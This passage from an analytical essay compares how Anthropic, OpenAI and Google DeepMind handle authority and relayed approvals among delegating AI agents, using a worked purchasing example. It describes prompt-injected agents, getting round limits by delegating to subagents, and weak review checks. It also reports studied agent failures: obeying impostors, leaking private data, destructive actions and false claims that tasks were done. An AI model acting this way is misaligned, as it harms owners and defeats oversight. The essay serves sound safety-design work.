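If Q has the authority to approve the change, Q's message can give F permission, and F does not need to hear from Mara. Otherwise, the message does not give F permission. F may still have permission because Mara approved the change, but then Q's message is only evidence of her approval.

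That evidence has to be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. The constitution asks Claude to check consequential approvals against other information, especially when an action could be harmful or irreversible, and to be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. F could reasonably accept Q's word that Mara wants black chairs instead of grey ones, but not Q's word on which bank account to pay, because the company may never recover money sent to the wrong one.

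When Claude writes to other agents, it should also make its instructions clear and any relevant approvals easy to verify. Q should therefore send F something F can check, such as a record signed by Mara. The signed credentials that South and colleagues and *AIP* describe could provide this. Without such a record, F has to ask Mara, or refuse or wait if it cannot contact her.

### OpenAI's rules for GPT

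OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document's central mechanism, the chain of command, which gives every instruction an authority level so that the model can resolve conflicts between them. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under the revised text, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

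*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new Model Spec with the old one and finds the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged. In the earlier version (OpenAI, 2025), tool output has no authority by default, though a developer or user can give it some. A parent agent that starts a subagent through a tool call will usually receive the subagent's report as tool output. A parent running on GPT should therefore treat the report as information rather than instructions, as a parent running on Claude should.

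Mowshowitz also points out a new rule that GPT should not use delegation or indirect action to get around restrictions. If Mara allowed P to appoint buyers but not to buy, the rule would forbid P from buying through a subagent, though this only works if the model follows the rule.

OpenAI's rule limits what the delegating agent may do, and Anthropic's rule on relayed approvals guides the agent that receives the message. The difference matters when one of the agents is unreliable. If hidden instructions on a web page have taken control of Q, a rule against misusing delegation will probably not restrain it, and the company has to depend on F's caution. If F is an ordinary program that carries out any correctly formatted request, the company has to depend on Q to follow that rule.

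The revised Model Spec also covers uncertain context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one of its examples, an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details. The agent has authority to pay, but the changed details make it less certain that the user would want this payment. Under this guidance, F would need to ask Mara even if Q had the power to approve the change. Preferences that a model infers from context also never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. P therefore cannot use the supplier Mara has banned on the grounds that she usually buys from the cheapest.

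GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects. It is also an open question whether a subagent's parent can tell it that the effects aren't real. If the parent counts as the subagent's user, a mistaken parent could tell the subagent that an order for desks is harmless when a supplier will actually deliver them.

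The revision also moved a broader section, on controlling and communicating side effects, from the root level, which only OpenAI can change, to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus thought this made no practical difference, given what users could already do. It could matter more in a chain of agents, where the "user" who overrides the rule may be another program.

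Anthropic and OpenAI agree that a message does not gain authority just because another agent sent it, and that an agent should not get around a limit by delegating. Anthropic is more explicit about Claude's role towards its subagents, while OpenAI addresses the use of delegation to evade restrictions more explicitly. Neither company's document sets out how permission is revoked, so what happens to S's permission when Q loses its own remains unsettled. The documents also do not replace a product's settings for delegation depth, tools or spending.

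### Google DeepMind's proposal

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026, is a framework for designers, not a set of rules for a particular model. It recommends that a delegate pass on only the permissions a subtask requires when it delegates again. If Q only has to compare prices, P should give it access to the catalogues and keep the permission to order. Hermes subagents inherit the parent's whole toolset, which does not meet this standard.

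Meta-permissions govern which permissions a delegate may grant. Mara could let P read catalogues, place orders and start subagents, but allow it to grant those subagents only the permission to read catalogues. Separating the permission to do something from the power to grant that permission is useful for AI agents because a model that is reliable enough to place orders may still be a poor judge of which other agents should place them.

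The framework recommends stricter limits for irreversible acts, such as deleting a database or sending an email to another company. It also takes account of how easily the delegator can verify the result. A mathematical proof can be checked automatically, so it matters little who wrote it, whereas open-ended research requires either a trusted delegate or extensive supervision.

A delegator can check a delegate's work by inspecting the result, asking an independent auditor, requiring a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, or having several evaluators compare their judgements. A second AI agent is a weaker check if it shares the delegate's faults. Hermes, for example, has a command that starts a separate reviewer with full access to the work. By default, the reviewer runs on the same model as the main agent and starts from the last ten messages between that agent and the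 user, so it may repeat a misunderstanding from those messages.

Accountability passes along the chain one step at a time. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B has to check C's work and sign a statement about it. A then checks B's work, including the evidence that B checked C. A therefore doesn't have to know every agent further down the chain, but a careless B can certify work it never read properly, so A would need to examine some of C's work directly, at least when the stakes are high.

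*Intelligent AI Delegation* explains how errors spread partly through the authority gradient, a term from aviation for a difference in rank or experience so large that it impedes communication. A subordinate may keep quiet about a mistake, and a superior may overestimate what the subordinate knows. An AI subagent trained to be agreeable may likewise carry out a bad instruction without objecting.

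The second idea is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking about them. In current models, this zone covers most requests that do not trigger a safety rule. A small misunderstanding can then pass from one agent to the next, because each sees a request that looks acceptable on its own. The proposed remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", in which an agent sometimes stops to question an ambiguous request even if it breaks no rule.

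That remedy would help if Mara asked for "the usual desks", P specified a brand, and Q ordered forty desks of that brand. Either agent could have asked how many she wanted. But every question takes time and adds to prompt fatigue, and the right amount of friction is an empirical question. *Intelligent AI Delegation* reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence about how many errors its measures would catch or how much legitimate work they would delay.

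### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) observed agents in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, file storage and memory that lasted between conversations, and they could run commands on a computer. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some normally and others trying to make them fail. The paper describes eleven failures in detail, along with some unsuccessful attempts to cause failures.

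Many of the failures concerned authority. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed private information to them and took destructive actions. One agent recognised an impostor in one conversation but accepted the same false identity in another. Unsafe practices also spread from agent to agent. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the computer's state showed it had not.

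The false reports are especially relevant to delegation because one agent can pass on another's. If Q tells P that it has cancelled an order, P may repeat this to Mara, and two agents then appear to confirm it. The supplier's record of the order is better evidence. In Hermes, likewise, the parent learns which programs have stopped from the software rather than from the child.

The study is good evidence that these failures can happen outside a simplified benchmark. It does not show how often they happen, since the researchers looked for failures and chose which cases to describe. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Most of the agents' confusion was about which people to obey, so the findings apply only indirectly to a parent agent and its subagents.

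For a tighter test of relayed approvals, researchers could give a model the same request from three sources: a user who can approve it, an agent that can approve it, and an agent that only reports an approval. If the tools and task stayed the same, comparing the model's behaviour across the three would show whether it distinguishes an approval from a report of one. Researchers could also test models as delegators by counting the permissions they give a subagent beyond those the subtask needs.

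### Rules in the model and limits around it

Reid and colleagues divide an AI agent into a model, which plans, and the software around it. Part of that software turns the model's output into actions and can pause for a person's approval. The constitution and the Model Spec shape the model. Tool lists, depth limits and approval settings are part of the software.

A rule in the model can cover situations that nobody listed in advance, but the model may not follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick reports. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that better-behaved models cannot replace explicit controls on what agents do. The review places the user at the top of a hierarchy, followed by the operator, the main agent, its subagents and their tools. The main agent in this hierarchy is not inherently trusted,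 so the software should check its proposed actions as well as those of its subagents.

A limit in the software can hold even when the model is confused or hijacked, as in Muruaga's tests of Bounded Agents, provided that every action passes through it. But such a limit applies only to what somebody thought to specify, and it usually cannot judge whether a permitted act makes sense. The purchasing case needs both:

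| Situation | Rule for the model | Limit in the software | What the limit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P has been told about a banned supplier and starts Q | Pass on clear instructions | The ordering system blocks the supplier | Bans that Mara mentioned only in conversation |
| Q reports that Mara approved new bank details | Treat this as a report and check it | The payment system requires Mara's signature | Changes that Mara signs without reading |
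| S reads a web page that tells it to order desks | Treat the page as information | A maximum total for S's orders | Unwanted orders within the total |
| P may appoint buyers but not buy | Do not buy through a subagent | Only administrators can register buyers | Instructions from P to a registered buyer |

When an act could do serious harm and a program can recognise it, a limit should come before the model's judgement. A change of bank details is easy to recognise, so the payment system can require Mara's signature every time, whether or not F notices that Q's message was only a report. The model's judgement is more useful for the forty desks, because software cannot easily tell whether a desk is wanted.

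This division works best inside one company. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The deploying organisation has less control in each than in the one before. Mara's company can change the software around P and Q, but if a marketplace runs S, the company can't inspect S's instructions or remove its tools, and it may not know which model S uses. It can still decide what its own payment system will accept from S.
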